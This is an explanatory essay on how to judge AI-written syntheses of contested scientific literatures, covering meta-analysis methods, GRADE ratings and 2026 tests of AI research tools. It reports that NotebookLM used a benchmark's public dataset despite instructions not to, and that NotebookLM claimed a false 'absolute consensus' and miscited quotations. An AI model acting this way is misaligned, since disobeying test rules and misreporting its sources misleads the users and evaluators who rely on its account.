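# Trusting AI-Produced Syntheses of Contested Scientific Literatures

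## What it takes to settle a conflicting literature

An AI synthesis is a report by an AI system on what a body of research shows. The system may be a general chatbot, a deep research tool (which runs many web searches by itself and writes a report with citations) or software that a research group built for reviewing studies. All three take over work that people have long done in systematic reviews, which follow a written plan for finding, selecting, appraising and combining all the studies on a question. A systematic review usually takes months and sometimes years, according to *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 422 published reviews built to test whether AI agents can do the same job.

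AI-produced syntheses are especially hard to judge when competent researchers have studied the same question and published opposite answers. A report that favors one side may be based on a fair weighing of all the studies or on only half of them, and the prose will be equally fluent either way.

In mathematics, a reader can check an AI-written proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step, although Lean certifies only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and a person still has to judge those. A synthesis, by contrast, generalises from observations. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) points out that no amount of data proves such a generalisation without a further assumption, such as a probability model.

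A reader can trace the steps the system took from question to verdict and check at each one whether it dealt with the disagreement or just left it out. To do this, the reader needs some idea of where disagreements come from.

### Why studies of one question disagree

Conflicting studies often address slightly different questions. One trial may enrol severely ill patients and another mild cases, or one may count relapses after six months and another after two years. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter in the handbook for review authors from the health-research organisation Cochrane, calls differences in participants, treatments and outcomes clinical diversity, and differences in design and measurement methodological diversity. When the patients differ, the treatment may really work better in some groups than in others, but when only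 the methods differ, the true effect may be the same in every study and the results biased to different degrees.

Chance alone can produce a good deal of disagreement between studies. Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 0.20 on some scale, and small studies estimate it with a standard error (the typical size of sampling error) of 0.20. Roughly one in six of those studies will produce an estimate below zero by chance, making the treatment look slightly harmful.

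Weak designs bias results in a particular direction. When patients or assessors know who received the treatment, or when many patients drop out, the estimate can be wrong, and a group of weak studies can all err in the same direction. In an earlier edition of its handbook, Cochrane warned that pooling sound studies with weak ones can produce a false positive if the weak ones exaggerate the effect, and a false negative if they understate it.

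Unpublished studies can also make a literature conflict. If small studies get published only when their results are striking, they will disagree with the large ones, and the cause will lie outside any single paper. Fraud adds made-up data. A journal can retract a fabricated trial, but the retraction doesn't correct reviews that have already pooled its results.

It is easy to count the same data twice. A research team may describe one trial in several articles, and a trial with three arms may enter a calculation as two comparisons that share a control group. Cochrane's conduct standards forbid this because it makes the pooled result look more precise than it is. The risk is greater for software that collects articles. Xie and colleagues distinguish a study from the articles that report it, but they score article records in their benchmark, so a good score does not show whether the system detected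 that two articles described the same patients.

### From question to verdict

Cochrane's *Exploring heterogeneity* (2022), a set of training slides, lists ten steps in a review, from defining the question to updating it once finished. Seven stages are enough here: question, search, screening, extraction, appraisal, pooling and verdict.

Reviewers usually frame the question with PICO, which stands for population, intervention, comparison and outcome. For example, one question in *MetaSyn* is whether continuing antidepressants after remission prevents relapse in people with major depression. The population is patients in remission, the intervention is continued treatment, the comparison is withdrawal of treatment, and the outcome is relapse. When nobody assigns the factor being studied, as with air pollution, an E for exposure replaces the I. Reviewers use these four elements to write the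 eligibility criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for which studies count as evidence. An AI system may receive the criteria from its user. If it gets only a sentence in a chat window, it has to write them itself, and Xie and colleagues found that machine-written criteria can differ a lot from those written by experts.

The next step is the search. Human reviewers run long strings of terms through several databases. An AI system writes its own queries, or ranks a stored collection by closeness to the question, and keeps the top results. Search quality is measured by recall, the share of relevant studies that the system found, and precision, the share of the studies it kept that are relevant. If 20 eligible studies exist and a system keeps 25, of which 15 are eligible, its recall is 75% and its precision 60%. In practice, the human reviewers' list is the reference standard for relevance,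 so recall measures agreement with them.

Screening means deciding whether each paper meets the criteria. People usually start with titles and abstracts and then read the full text of those that remain, and they too lose some eligible studies. A language model can read each record alongside the criteria and return a decision. Topic is a poor guide to eligibility because two papers may look alike even though one has the wrong comparison group or too short a follow-up. Losses also compound across stages. If a search finds 90% of the eligible studies and screening keeps 90% of those, 81% remain. Some systems record every decision, so a reader can later sample the rejected studies, while others list only the papers they cited.

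During extraction, the reviewer records an effect and its standard error from each study. Language models can interpret tables and figures, as King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of automated research. The mistakes to fear are mundane ones, such as entering standard errors in a field meant for standard deviations, an example Deeks and colleagues give. Because standard errors are smaller than standard deviations, the study's confidence interval comes out far too narrow and no longer overlaps with the others, so a data-entry error looks like a scientific controversy.

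Appraisal means judging how far to trust each study by checking who assigned the patients and how, who knew which treatment each patient received, and how many dropped out. A model can make the same checks from a paper's methods section, but a plain request to summarise the literature doesn't require it to.

Pooling, which reviewers call meta-analysis, combines the extracted numbers into one estimate. Agents like those King describes write and run code, so they can do this calculation properly. A system can also skip the calculation and weigh the studies in words, but then the reader has no weights to inspect. Published scores often omit this stage. *MetaSyn* covers retrieval, selection and the written synthesis, but not extraction or statistics, because scoring those would require a separately built table of every study's effect.

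Finally, reviewers give a verdict on what the evidence shows and how sure anyone can be of it. When they write up the review, they follow PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses), a guideline on what to disclose, such as the databases, the search terms, and the numbers of studies kept and dropped. Because PRISMA covers reporting, not the quality of the review itself, a poor review can still comply with it fully.

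### What one deletion does to a pooled result

Most pooling methods are variations on a weighted average. In the common inverse-variance method, each study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, so precise studies count for more:

pooled effect = Σ(Yᵢ / SEᵢ²) / Σ(1 / SEᵢ²)

Here Yᵢ is the effect in study i and SEᵢ is its standard error. The variance of the pooled effect is one divided by the sum of the weights (Veroniki, 2018, lecture). The square root of that variance is the pooled effect's standard error, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 of these standard errors to either side of the pooled effect.

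Take three invented studies of one treatment, where a positive effect means benefit.

| Study | Effect | Standard error | 95% interval | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.79 | 25 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.40 | 100 |
| C | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.25 to 0.15 | 100 |

The weighted effects sum to 10 + 20 − 5 = 25 and the weights to 225, so the pooled effect is 25/225, or 0.11. Its standard error is 1/√225, about 0.067. The interval runs from −0.02 to 0.24, so the treatment might do nothing or might help a fair amount.

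Q measures how much the studies disagree. It is the sum of their squared distances from the pooled effect, each multiplied by the study's weight, and here it is 5.47. If chance alone separated the studies, Q would average 2, the number of studies minus one (the degrees of freedom, df). Statisticians call variation beyond chance heterogeneity and usually measure it with I², which Higgins, Thompson and colleagues (2003) presented to a medical readership in *Measuring inconsistency in meta-analyses*. *Uncertainty in heterogeneity estimates in meta-analyses* gives the formula as (Q − df)/Q × 100%. For the three studies, that is 3.47/5.47, or 63%. By the rough guide of Deeks and colleagues, values from 50% to 90% may represent substantial heterogeneity.

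Removing study C makes the mixed field appear unanimous. The weighted effects now sum to 30 and the weights to 125, so the pooled effect is 0.24, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.42. Q falls to 0.80, below its expected value of 1, so I² is negative, which statisticians report as 0% by convention.

| Analysis | Pooled effect | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.11 | −0.02 to 0.24 | 63% |
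| C left out | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.42 | 0% |
| B counted twice | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 | 50% |

Double counting causes a similar problem. If a synthesis counts study B twice, for example because a conference paper and a journal article both reported it, the interval excludes zero even though nobody has collected new data.

This can happen without bad intent. A search may miss study C because it uses another word for the treatment, or a screening model may misread the comparison group. Readers can't detect the omission from the output, since a field in real agreement would also produce an I² of 0%. They can tell the two cases apart only from the list of what the system left out. Deeks and colleagues generally advise against deliberately excluding a study because of its result. Doing so can introduce bias, and a pretext can always be found because almost any study differs from the rest in some respect.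 They recommend running the analysis both with and without the outlying study.

The calculation above also assumes that all three studies estimate one true effect. A random-effects model instead lets the true effects vary around an average. It gives small studies relatively more weight, and in this example the most basic version moves the estimate to 0.14 and widens the interval, which now runs from −0.09 to 0.38. The wider interval appropriately reflects greater uncertainty. Deeks and colleagues add that the model does not resolve the disagreement between studies, and that it is always better to look for its causes.

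I² deserves less trust than it usually gets. Higgins and López-López (2025), in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, stress that it measures how badly the results overlap, given their sampling error, and not how far apart the effects are on the original scale. The same spread of true effects produces a higher I² when the studies are larger. I² also depends on the estimator. For 13 trials of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, the usual value is 92%, but other defensible formulas give values from 47% to 94%. I² is volatile when there are few studies, and health meta-analyses contain a median of three. For the three invented studies, the formula that Higgins and Thompson originally proposed gives an interval around the 63% that runs from 0% to about 90%.

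### Certainty, and four meanings of "resolved"

After calculating a pooled estimate and its interval, reviewers still have to judge how far to rely on it. Cochrane and more than a hundred other organisations use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, define certainty as the extent to which one can be confident that an estimate is close to the quantity of interest. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other designs usually starts at low. Reviewers then take off a level, or two in severe cases, for each of five problems: risk of bias, unexplained inconsistency, indirectness (the patients or outcomes studied differ somewhat from those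 in the question), imprecision and publication bias. They can raise the grade of non-randomised evidence for large effects, among other things.

Reviewers grade the evidence for each outcome separately, so one set of trials can receive several grades. In the handbook's example of compression stockings on long flights, the evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots is rated high, with nine trials of 2,637 passengers showing about a tenth of the risk among those who wore them. The evidence on clots in the superficial veins is rated moderate because the confidence interval includes no difference. The evidence on swollen legs is rated low because nobody had validated the swelling scale and the assessors knew who wore stockings. An AI report that calls the evidence on stockings "strong" conflates these three grades.

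Deleting study C raises the estimate, and it can also raise the GRADE rating of confidence in that estimate. If A, B and C were well-run randomised trials, a reviewer could reasonably take off one level for inconsistency and another for imprecision, which would leave the rating at low. Without C, the results are no longer inconsistent and the interval excludes zero, so the rating might stay at moderate or even high.

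When a report declares a dispute resolved, it may mean any of four things, and they call for different evidence.

Researchers can estimate the average effect by pooling studies, but this settles less than it may seem to. Deeks and colleagues note that with many studies, the confidence interval around the average can be very narrow even when effects vary widely between studies. Two opposing camps can then both be right about their own patients.

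Reviewers may be able to explain why studies disagree. For example, surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery benefits patients who have symptoms and a narrowing of 70% to 99%, if the surgeon is skilled, but appears to harm patients without symptoms whose narrowing is below 30%. An average over both groups would describe neither, so Schünemann and colleagues suggest summarizing each separately. Explaining the disagreement is probably the most useful way to end a dispute. But it is hard to do by pooling published results, because most Cochrane reviews contain too few studies to search reliably for causes, and explanations that reviewers devise after seeing the results are hypotheses at best.

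The reviewers may instead have shown that one side's studies are flawed. They have to argue this from the studies' methods, ideally using criteria they set before anyone looked at the results. Otherwise, it amounts to dropping study C because it is inconvenient. This claim needs the most scrutiny in an AI synthesis, because a language model can easily write a plausible reason for setting a paper aside.

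The last possibility is that the evidence is insufficient and the reviewers can show why. A Cochrane review comparing surgery for a slipped disc with conservative treatment had only one study of symptoms after a year or more. That study had not properly concealed the allocation of patients, and the surgeon, who knew which patients had had the operation, rated the outcome on a crude scale. "Uncertain" was the right verdict, and a system that declared either treatment better would have been wrong.

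Scoring schemes can blur the differences between a well-measured zero, an active dispute and a lack of data. Xie and colleagues label each published conclusion Positive, Negative or Mixed, and Mixed covers conflicting, null, heterogeneous and merely descriptive conclusions. That is workable for 422 reviews, but a system can assign the Mixed label correctly without telling those three situations apart.

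### How well human reviews replicate

Holding AI syntheses to a standard that people do not meet would be unfair. Matthew Page of Monash University and colleagues have measured how reproducible human reviews are, and found that it depends on which part of the review is repeated.

The arithmetic in published meta-analyses is sound. *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* (Nguyen, McKenzie, Page and colleagues, 2025) tried to recalculate 121 meta-analyses from the original data or from the numbers in the published review. In 104 of them (86%), the new estimate and the width of its interval came within 10% of the original. Seven differed by more and ten lacked the necessary data, but no recalculation changed a conclusion. The data were harder to obtain. Of the 118 authors whom the team asked for files or code, 22 supplied any.

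The stages of a systematic review before the arithmetic are less stable than the arithmetic itself. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie, Page and colleagues, 2026), two information specialists, each with over 25 years' experience, reran the original database searches from ten health reviews. Of the 43 searches with a published record count, one specialist's count differed from the original by more than 10% in 25 searches, and the other's did in 21. Although the specialists worked from the same written strategy, their counts also differed from each other by more than 10% in 14 of 45 searches.

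Two other researchers, who did not know the original results, then screened the full texts, extracted the data and recalculated the first meta-analysis in each review. They disagreed with the original reviewers on 13 of 185 articles. Eight of the ten pooled results differed from the originals by more than 10%, and in one the statistical significance changed because of a mistaken decision about a single study. After the team looked at the original answers and corrected its own errors, five results still differed by more than 10%, but none differed in direction or significance. Vague eligibility criteria and unclear rules for choosing among several results in one paper explained much of the remaining disagreement. The original reviewers had also made some clear extraction errors, such as counting participants twice.

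Human experts who repeat a review often get a somewhat different number but seldom reach a different conclusion. The rate of changed conclusions is uncertain, because finding none in ten reviews is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. When some doubtful data were handled differently, two of the ten conclusions did change, and one of those reversed direction. Hamilton and colleagues also cite an older replication of 16 meta-analyses of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome, in which corrections reversed the statistical significance of four. Those meta-analyses had missed 22 eligible trials and included 35 ineligible ones.

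The ten reviews were also an easy test. All had unusually complete reporting, and the replicators received the candidate articles in full text, so they never had to screen titles and abstracts. An AI system that starts with only a question has more chances to make mistakes. The closest human equivalent would be many teams working separately on one question. *The REPRISE project* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021) included this in the original plan, which proposed giving each of two reviews to 15 teams and another 30 reviews to one team each. The published study has ten reviews and one replication team for the meta-analyses, so it doesn't show how much independent teams would differ. Even close agreement would not establish that the answer is valid, as Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge, because two teams that follow the same faulty plan can reach the same faulty result.

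## A test on a literature of 102 known papers

Counting what an AI synthesis left out is usually impossible because nobody has a complete list of what it should have included. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* by choosing a small area of meteorology where such a list already existed.

The Spanish plume is a weather pattern that often comes before severe thunderstorms in western Europe. A layer of hot, dry air flows north and settles over warm air near the ground, acting as a lid until storms break through it. In 2025 David Schultz of the University of Manchester and two co-authors published a review of the papers that use the phrase. They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of two meteorological societies, and found 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023. Of these, 84 mention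 the plume only in passing, 14 use it as an integral part of their argument and four are specifically about it. Al Kalbani and colleagues call the last two groups, 18 papers in all, substantial.

With a closed list, the researchers can see which papers a tool missed, then look up the journal, year and publisher of each to work out why. They can also give a tool all 102 papers and test its reading separately from its searching. But people made the list, and it leaves out papers that describe the same weather under another name.

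The field is also muddled, which makes it a good test of whether a synthesis is overconfident. Carlson and Ludlam, who first described the mechanism in 1968, meant the dry air aloft, but some later papers apply the name to humid air near the ground. Papers also disagree about whether the air comes from Spain, North Africa or both, often without offering evidence. Schultz, Kirshbaum and Young, in *Europe's Elevated Mixed Layer*, a conference abstract from November 2025, call the picture in the 102 papers "unevidenced, inconsistent, unclear, and inaccurate". They traced the air in one storm case from July 2015 and found that most of what reached Britain had not crossed the Iberian Peninsula. An accurate synthesis would have to report this confusion.

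In one earlier comparison, *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, Sollini, Pini and colleagues compared six language models with human researchers on the separate tasks of a medical review. In another, Al Kalbani and colleagues followed one set of papers from the search to the finished text, which two specialists scored without knowing which tool wrote it.

### Finding the papers

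The tests ran in July and August 2026, and the tools' makers have released newer models since. Three of the tools were deep research tools, and two were coding agents, which run on the user's own computer and can operate a browser with the user's logins. All ran on entry-level paid plans, which limit how much a deep research tool can search in each run.

| Tool | Model | Papers found, of 102 | Found after library login |
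|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (coding agent) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code (coding agent) | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | not tested |

A sixth tool, NotebookLM, running on Gemini 3.5, answers from documents the user uploads. The researchers threw out its search results because it had used the benchmark's public dataset despite instructions not to.

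Each tool received the same prompt, a request to find as many papers containing the phrase as possible, with a list of the four sources the human reviewers had searched. The best tool found 41% of the 102 papers, and the five tools together found 57 papers. Individual tools found between 4 and 12 of the 18 substantial papers. Every paper the tools named was real.

Gemini reported that 35 papers had passed its screening but named only 16. Some of the other 19 may be among the 45 that nobody found, but readers can't check which papers were counted when they get a total without a list.

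The table is a poor guide to which model is best, because the researchers did not hold logins and browser settings constant across the five searches and ran each tool only once.

### Paywalls, robot filters and scanned pages

To isolate the effect of access, Al Kalbani and colleagues ran Codex and Claude Code twice with an identical prompt, first with the browser's cookies cleared and then with the lead author signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. Codex found 42 papers without the login and 82 with it, and Claude Code found 15 and 79. Most of the gain came from journals on the publisher Wiley's platform, which hold 62 of the 102 papers. Codex found 21 of those without the login and 53 with it, and Claude Code found 12 and 53.

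Paywalls account for part of this. Web of Science requires a subscription, and even subscribers can search only titles, abstracts and keywords. It returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", against 183 from Google Scholar, which searches full texts. Most of the papers use the phrase only once, so a tool that can't search their full text is unlikely to find them.

Other papers were free to read, but websites blocked the software. The American Meteorological Society opens its articles to everyone a year after publication. Its site blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so Claude Code found none of the society's 11 papers before the login. Codex could access the same site and found eight. Google Scholar interrupted Codex with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop robots, and cut Claude Code off after 15 results.

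The third obstacle was that some older articles are online only as scanned images. For articles in the journal *Weather* from before about 2005, Wiley's site provides only the reference list as text, and a phrase search can't match words in an image. The tools found 2 of the 11 *Weather* papers from that period and 7 of the 11 equally old papers in other journals. No tool found a 1998 *Weather* study by Gray and Marshall, one of the four papers specifically about the plume.

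Website owners set the robot filters and sometimes change them. Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). Lloyd, who runs a company that controls access to scholarly sites, complains in *Love, Death & Robots* (2026) that Cloudflare's strict setting also blocks text-mining tools that publishers want to admit, and even human readers who come through a university's proxy server. Hansen reports in *The User Has Changed. Has Scholarly Publishing?* (2026) that the JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, blocked all AI crawlers in early 2024 and readmitted selected ones in autumn 2025. Two AI syntheses of the same question, made a year apart, could therefore rest on different evidence even if nobody had published anything in between. For this reason, Al Kalbani and colleagues advise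 users to check the search record to see where the tool was blocked.

They conclude that access, more than capability, limited what the tools found. For this task I think that is mostly right, with two reservations. The login both opened subscriptions and got the agents past sites that had blocked them, and the test can't separate the two effects. The task also made access unusually important, because the tools were searching for an exact phrase that 84 of the 102 papers use only in passing. In most systematic reviews, an eligible study's title or abstract shows its subject and is often free to read, and the harder job is recognising that the study is relevant.

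When tools had to recognize relevant papers, they missed many that were free to read. In February and March 2025, Lau and Golder put the questions of four published health reviews to Elicit, a commercial research assistant. They report in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (2025) that its average recall was 39.5%, against 94.5% for the original searches. Elicit keeps only its 500 top-ranked papers, and across the four reviews its search failed to retrieve 76 eligible studies that were in the index it used, 51 of them open access. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) cites the 39.5% as confirmation that tools miss literature because they are restricted to open-access sources, but Lau and Golder's counts suggest that the 500-paper limit is a better explanation for these misses.

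An earlier version of ChatGPT's deep research tool did about as badly on PubMed, a medical database whose abstracts anyone can read. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, a test on dental implants, it ended up with 11 of the 23 relevant articles. It took 19 minutes, while the two human reviewers took 13 and 15 hours.

These products do not index some evidence, so a login would not help. For *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Platforms to Support Searches in Evidence Synthesis Studies* (2026), Sousa-Pinto, Bognanni and colleagues searched Elicit and two similar platforms in November 2024 for trials of mometasone, a nasal spray for hay fever. Their own systematic review had included 32 trials. The platforms found 18 of the 21 that were full papers with a DOI (the standard identifier for online articles) and none of the other 11, nine of which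 were unpublished trials with results in a registry.

Leaving out the trials that the platforms missed hardly changed the pooled results, but it did change the certainty of evidence. For nasal symptoms in seasonal hay fever, the average benefit was 0.95 points with all 17 trials and 0.98 with the eight that the platforms found. The full review rated the certainty for that outcome as moderate because the trials were inconsistent. With only the eight trials, the rating would have been high, leaving publication bias aside. Losing study C had the same effect in the invented example, although the estimate also rose there.

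### The "missing middle"

In August 2026 the writing scholars Poe and Dryer published *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* in The Chronicle of Higher Education. According to a summary by Al Kalbani and colleagues, Poe and Dryer observed that AI-written reviews cite a handful of founding papers from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster from 2023 onward, with little in between. They blamed publishers' paywalls. But without a full list of the literature, nobody can tell whether the reviews missed papers from those years or few were published.

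The Spanish plume papers allow a partial check. Together the five tools found 21 of the 27 papers from 2020 onward (78%) but only 34 of the 71 from 1995 to 2019 (48%), so they did cover the middle period less well. Only four papers predate 1995, too few to test the other half of the claim. The tools found two of these, Carlson and Ludlam's original description and the 1986 article that popularised the name, which fits the pattern but is weak evidence for it.

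The login results support the paywall explanation for Codex, but only partly for Claude Code. With library access, Codex found 72% of the papers from before 2000 and 74% of those from 2020 onward, so its preference for recent work almost disappeared. Claude Code improved in both periods but still found only 39% of the older papers, against 93% of the recent ones, so something besides subscriptions was limiting it.

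*Citing Less Critically* (2026) finds that language models tend to cite older papers than people do, especially when the citation draws a contrast with other work. For contrasting citations, the gap was between 1.6 and 3.1 years for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen2.5 72B. If a synthesis's dissenting papers are older than its supporting ones, an ongoing dispute can look like a past one. However, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that people who write with language models cite newer and less-cited work than other authors do. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the tool and the task, so it makes more sense to plot the dates of the cited papers than to assume that the old ones are missing.

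### Reading the papers

The choice of papers can determine what a review concludes. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) had one language model write two reviews on changing food systems with the same prompt. The papers came from a pool of 280. The model picked them for the first review, and the researchers picked them for the second. The selections overlapped by only 20%. The first review was mainstream and technocratic, while the second was critical and attentive to power, though nobody had asked for either slant.

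Al Kalbani and colleagues removed this source of variation by giving Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM all 102 papers as PDFs. Each tool had to build a database with one row per paper and 17 columns, including how the paper used the term, the origin it gave for the air and its evidence for that origin. Each row also needed a supporting quotation with its page number. The researchers then compared the rows with the human reviewers' database, and a script looked up every quotation in the PDFs.

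| | Codex | NotebookLM | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial papers recognised, of 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Passing mentions classed as substantial, of 84 | 66 (79%) | 65 (77%) | 34 (40%) |
| Quotations that matched word for word | 100 of 100 | 94 of 101 | 101 of 101 |
| Matching quotations on the page given | 100 of 100 | 42 of 94 | 98 of 101 |

The perfect scores in the first row are less impressive than they look. Codex classed 84 of the 102 papers as substantial, and a tool that classed all 102 that way would also have found all 18. Its precision would have been 18%, compared with 21% for Codex, 22% for NotebookLM and 35% for Claude Code.

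The researchers treated the human classification as correct throughout, so some of the errors may be disagreements about what counts as a passing mention. But that could hardly explain 66 errors out of 84. NotebookLM also attributed topics to papers that didn't discuss them. The human reviewers had marked seven papers as describing a prefrontal trough, a line of low pressure ahead of a cold front. NotebookLM identified six of the seven and added 33 others.

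Mistaking mentions for discussions is a serious fault when a literature is in dispute. Suppose one paper argues that the air comes from Spain and 30 others repeat this in their introductions. A tool that treats all 31 as discussions of the question will report broad support for a claim that only one team investigated. This error is a looser form of the double counting that narrowed the confidence interval in the three-study example.

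Codex had the best quotations but the worst classification. All 100 of its quotations were accurate and on the right page, yet a reader who checked them would have learned almost nothing about whether Codex understood how the papers used the term. NotebookLM's seven faulty quotations came from the right papers, but the tool had dropped or changed words without marking the changes.

### Writing the synthesis

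The same three tools then wrote a critical synthesis of the 102 papers under ten headings, including areas of agreement, disagreements and research gaps. The prompt required the tools to cite a source and page for every claim, use no outside knowledge and call something a consensus only if the papers demonstrated one.

Two experts scored the results under each heading from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without knowing which tool had written which result. They were Schultz, the lead author of the human review, and Alexandra Anderson-Frey of the University of Washington, who studies severe storms and had no part in that review. The table gives their average scores for accuracy, for insight, and across all five criteria.

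| Tool | Schultz: accuracy | Schultz: insight | Schultz: overall | Anderson-Frey: accuracy | Anderson-Frey: insight | Anderson-Frey: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.32 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.82 |
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.68 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.78 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.34 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.92 |

The two experts disagreed widely. Schultz put Claude Code well ahead and Codex last, while Anderson-Frey saw almost no difference between the three and put Codex slightly ahead. They gave the same score in 24% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from random scoring. Schultz also scored almost a full point higher on average. These ratings can't support a ranking of the tools. Both experts rated every tool's text as more accurate than insightful, although Schultz's two scores for Claude Code differed by only a tenth of a point. Anderson-Frey called the output "fine,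 but quite uninsightful".

The prompt was partly responsible for that. Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge that every rule in it penalised unsupported statements and none rewarded justified interpretations, so the safest course for a tool was to report only what papers said. A prompt that encouraged interpretation might have produced more insight, and perhaps more errors. The prompt also helped the tools, because four of its ten headings came from problems that the human review had already identified. The test therefore can't show whether a tool would have noticed the confusion over the term without that help.

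Even with these precautions, NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus" in the section on areas of agreement. This is false consensus, a report of agreement where the literature is divided or uncertain. Schultz noted that all three tools used unusually confident language in that section. The heading may have contributed, since tools tend to produce text that fits a heading. But the prompt included an instruction against such claims, so a user who types a plain question into a chat window has no reason to expect more restraint.

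NotebookLM used only two direct quotations in its synthesis and cited both incorrectly. It attributed one to a 2024 paper by Fery and Faranda on windstorms in France, citing a page that the paper doesn't have. The sentence appears word for word in a referee's comment on their manuscript. It is unclear how the sentence reached a tool that was supposed to work only from the 102 files. This kind of error could do damage in a contested field, because referees often write to object, and a reader would mistake the objection for the authors' view. The other quotation, from a 2005 paper by Schultz, had the wrong page number.

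One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, but the original 1968 definition describes warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the 102 papers contain the same mistake, so a reader who checked the citations could well have found support for it. Recognizing the error required knowing the original definition. The experts caught similar errors, such as a claim that a warm conveyor belt, which is a current of rising warm air, brought in cooler air.

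The number of papers cited did not indicate quality either. Claude Code cited all 18 substantial papers, but it cited 79 papers in total, and a random draw of 79 would have included about 14 of the 18. Codex cited only 27 papers, and 13 of them were substantial, compared with about five in a random draw of that size. So Codex chose its sources fairly well when writing, although it had labelled most of the passing mentions as substantial in its database. However, it cited seven of the eight informative papers from before 2020 and only two of the six published since. This bias towards older papers is the reverse of the age bias in the searches, and paywalls can't have caused it, because Codex had every file.

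The tools did rather better at proposing future research. Codex and Claude Code both suggested settling the definition and tracing the origin of the air across many events, which is close to what the human review recommends. NotebookLM mostly repeated gaps already named in the papers. The human review had been public for more than a year by then, so the models may have seen it in training, which would inflate their results here and elsewhere in the test.

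These results come from one narrow topic, one run per task and general-purpose products, so a specialised review tool or a second run might do better or worse. The results on quotations are the easiest to act on. A script could check every quotation in the databases, because each was in its own row with a paper and a page number. Schultz had to find and check the quotations in the syntheses by hand, and he checked only the first two of the ten sections in Claude Code's long text. Al Kalbani and colleagues therefore suggest asking a tool for a database as well as a synthesis. The column to read first is the one on how each paper bears on the question, since the tools got that wrong most often and no script can check it. A reader can open a dozen papers that a tool has marked as central and count how many investigate the question at all.

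## Which eligible studies AI systems leave out

In the Spanish plume test, logins and robot filters kept the tools from accessing many papers. *MetaSyn*, which Xie and colleagues published in June 2026, removes that obstacle by having every system search the same stored pool of 140,585 PubMed records. The reference standard for each question is the list of studies in a published review.

About 50 annotators, most of them students, screened 34,375 articles from Nature Portfolio journals and kept 422 reviews whose included studies they could identify in full. The team then searched PubMed for each study's title and counted the papers it found as eligible for that review. It also added related records from the same searches to the pool of papers, so the pool contains many that are on topic but ineligible. The team tested systems on 86 of the reviews, which had an average of 19.5 eligible papers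 each, and used the others to train a search program. An earlier release by Xie and colleagues had 442 reviews, 88 of them for testing, so figures quoted from it differ slightly.

Each record keeps its PubMed number from the search to the final report, so the team can see where an eligible paper went missing. A retrieval loss is an eligible paper that the search never returned, and a selection loss is one that the search returned but the report does not list among the included studies. A better search engine or a library login can fix retrieval losses but not selection losses.

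### Found and then dropped

The simplest systems in the test work in one pass. The search program ranks the pool by relevance to the question and passes the top 200 records to a language model, along with the review's eligibility criteria. The model then writes the whole report, with a list of the studies it includes. On average, the top 200 contained 91.7% of the eligible papers, but the reports listed at most 51.2%.

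| System | Eligible papers retrieved | Eligible papers listed | Precision of the list | Papers listed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.7% | 51.2% | 71.1% | 12.6 |
| One pass, GLM-5.1 | 91.7% | 51.0% | 73.5% | 12.0 |
| One pass, GPT-5.4 | 91.7% | 48.4% | 76.5% | 10.2 |
| ProtoMA, GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 39.3% | 62.9% | 9.3 |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 30.3% | 76.7% | 5.5 |

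Open Deep Research listed only 27.2% of the eligible papers, even fewer than GPT-Researcher, a similar deep research tool. Most of what the systems listed was correct, and nearly every entry matched a record in the pool, so a reader who looked up every citation in one of these reports would find little wrong.

The team varied how many records GPT-5.4 received for 12 of the reviews and found that more records helped only up to a point. Increasing the number from 5 to 200 raised the share of eligible papers the model received from 33.4% to 91.0%, while the share it listed rose from 17.5% to 36.5%. The listed share fell by about four percentage points between 100 and 200 records.

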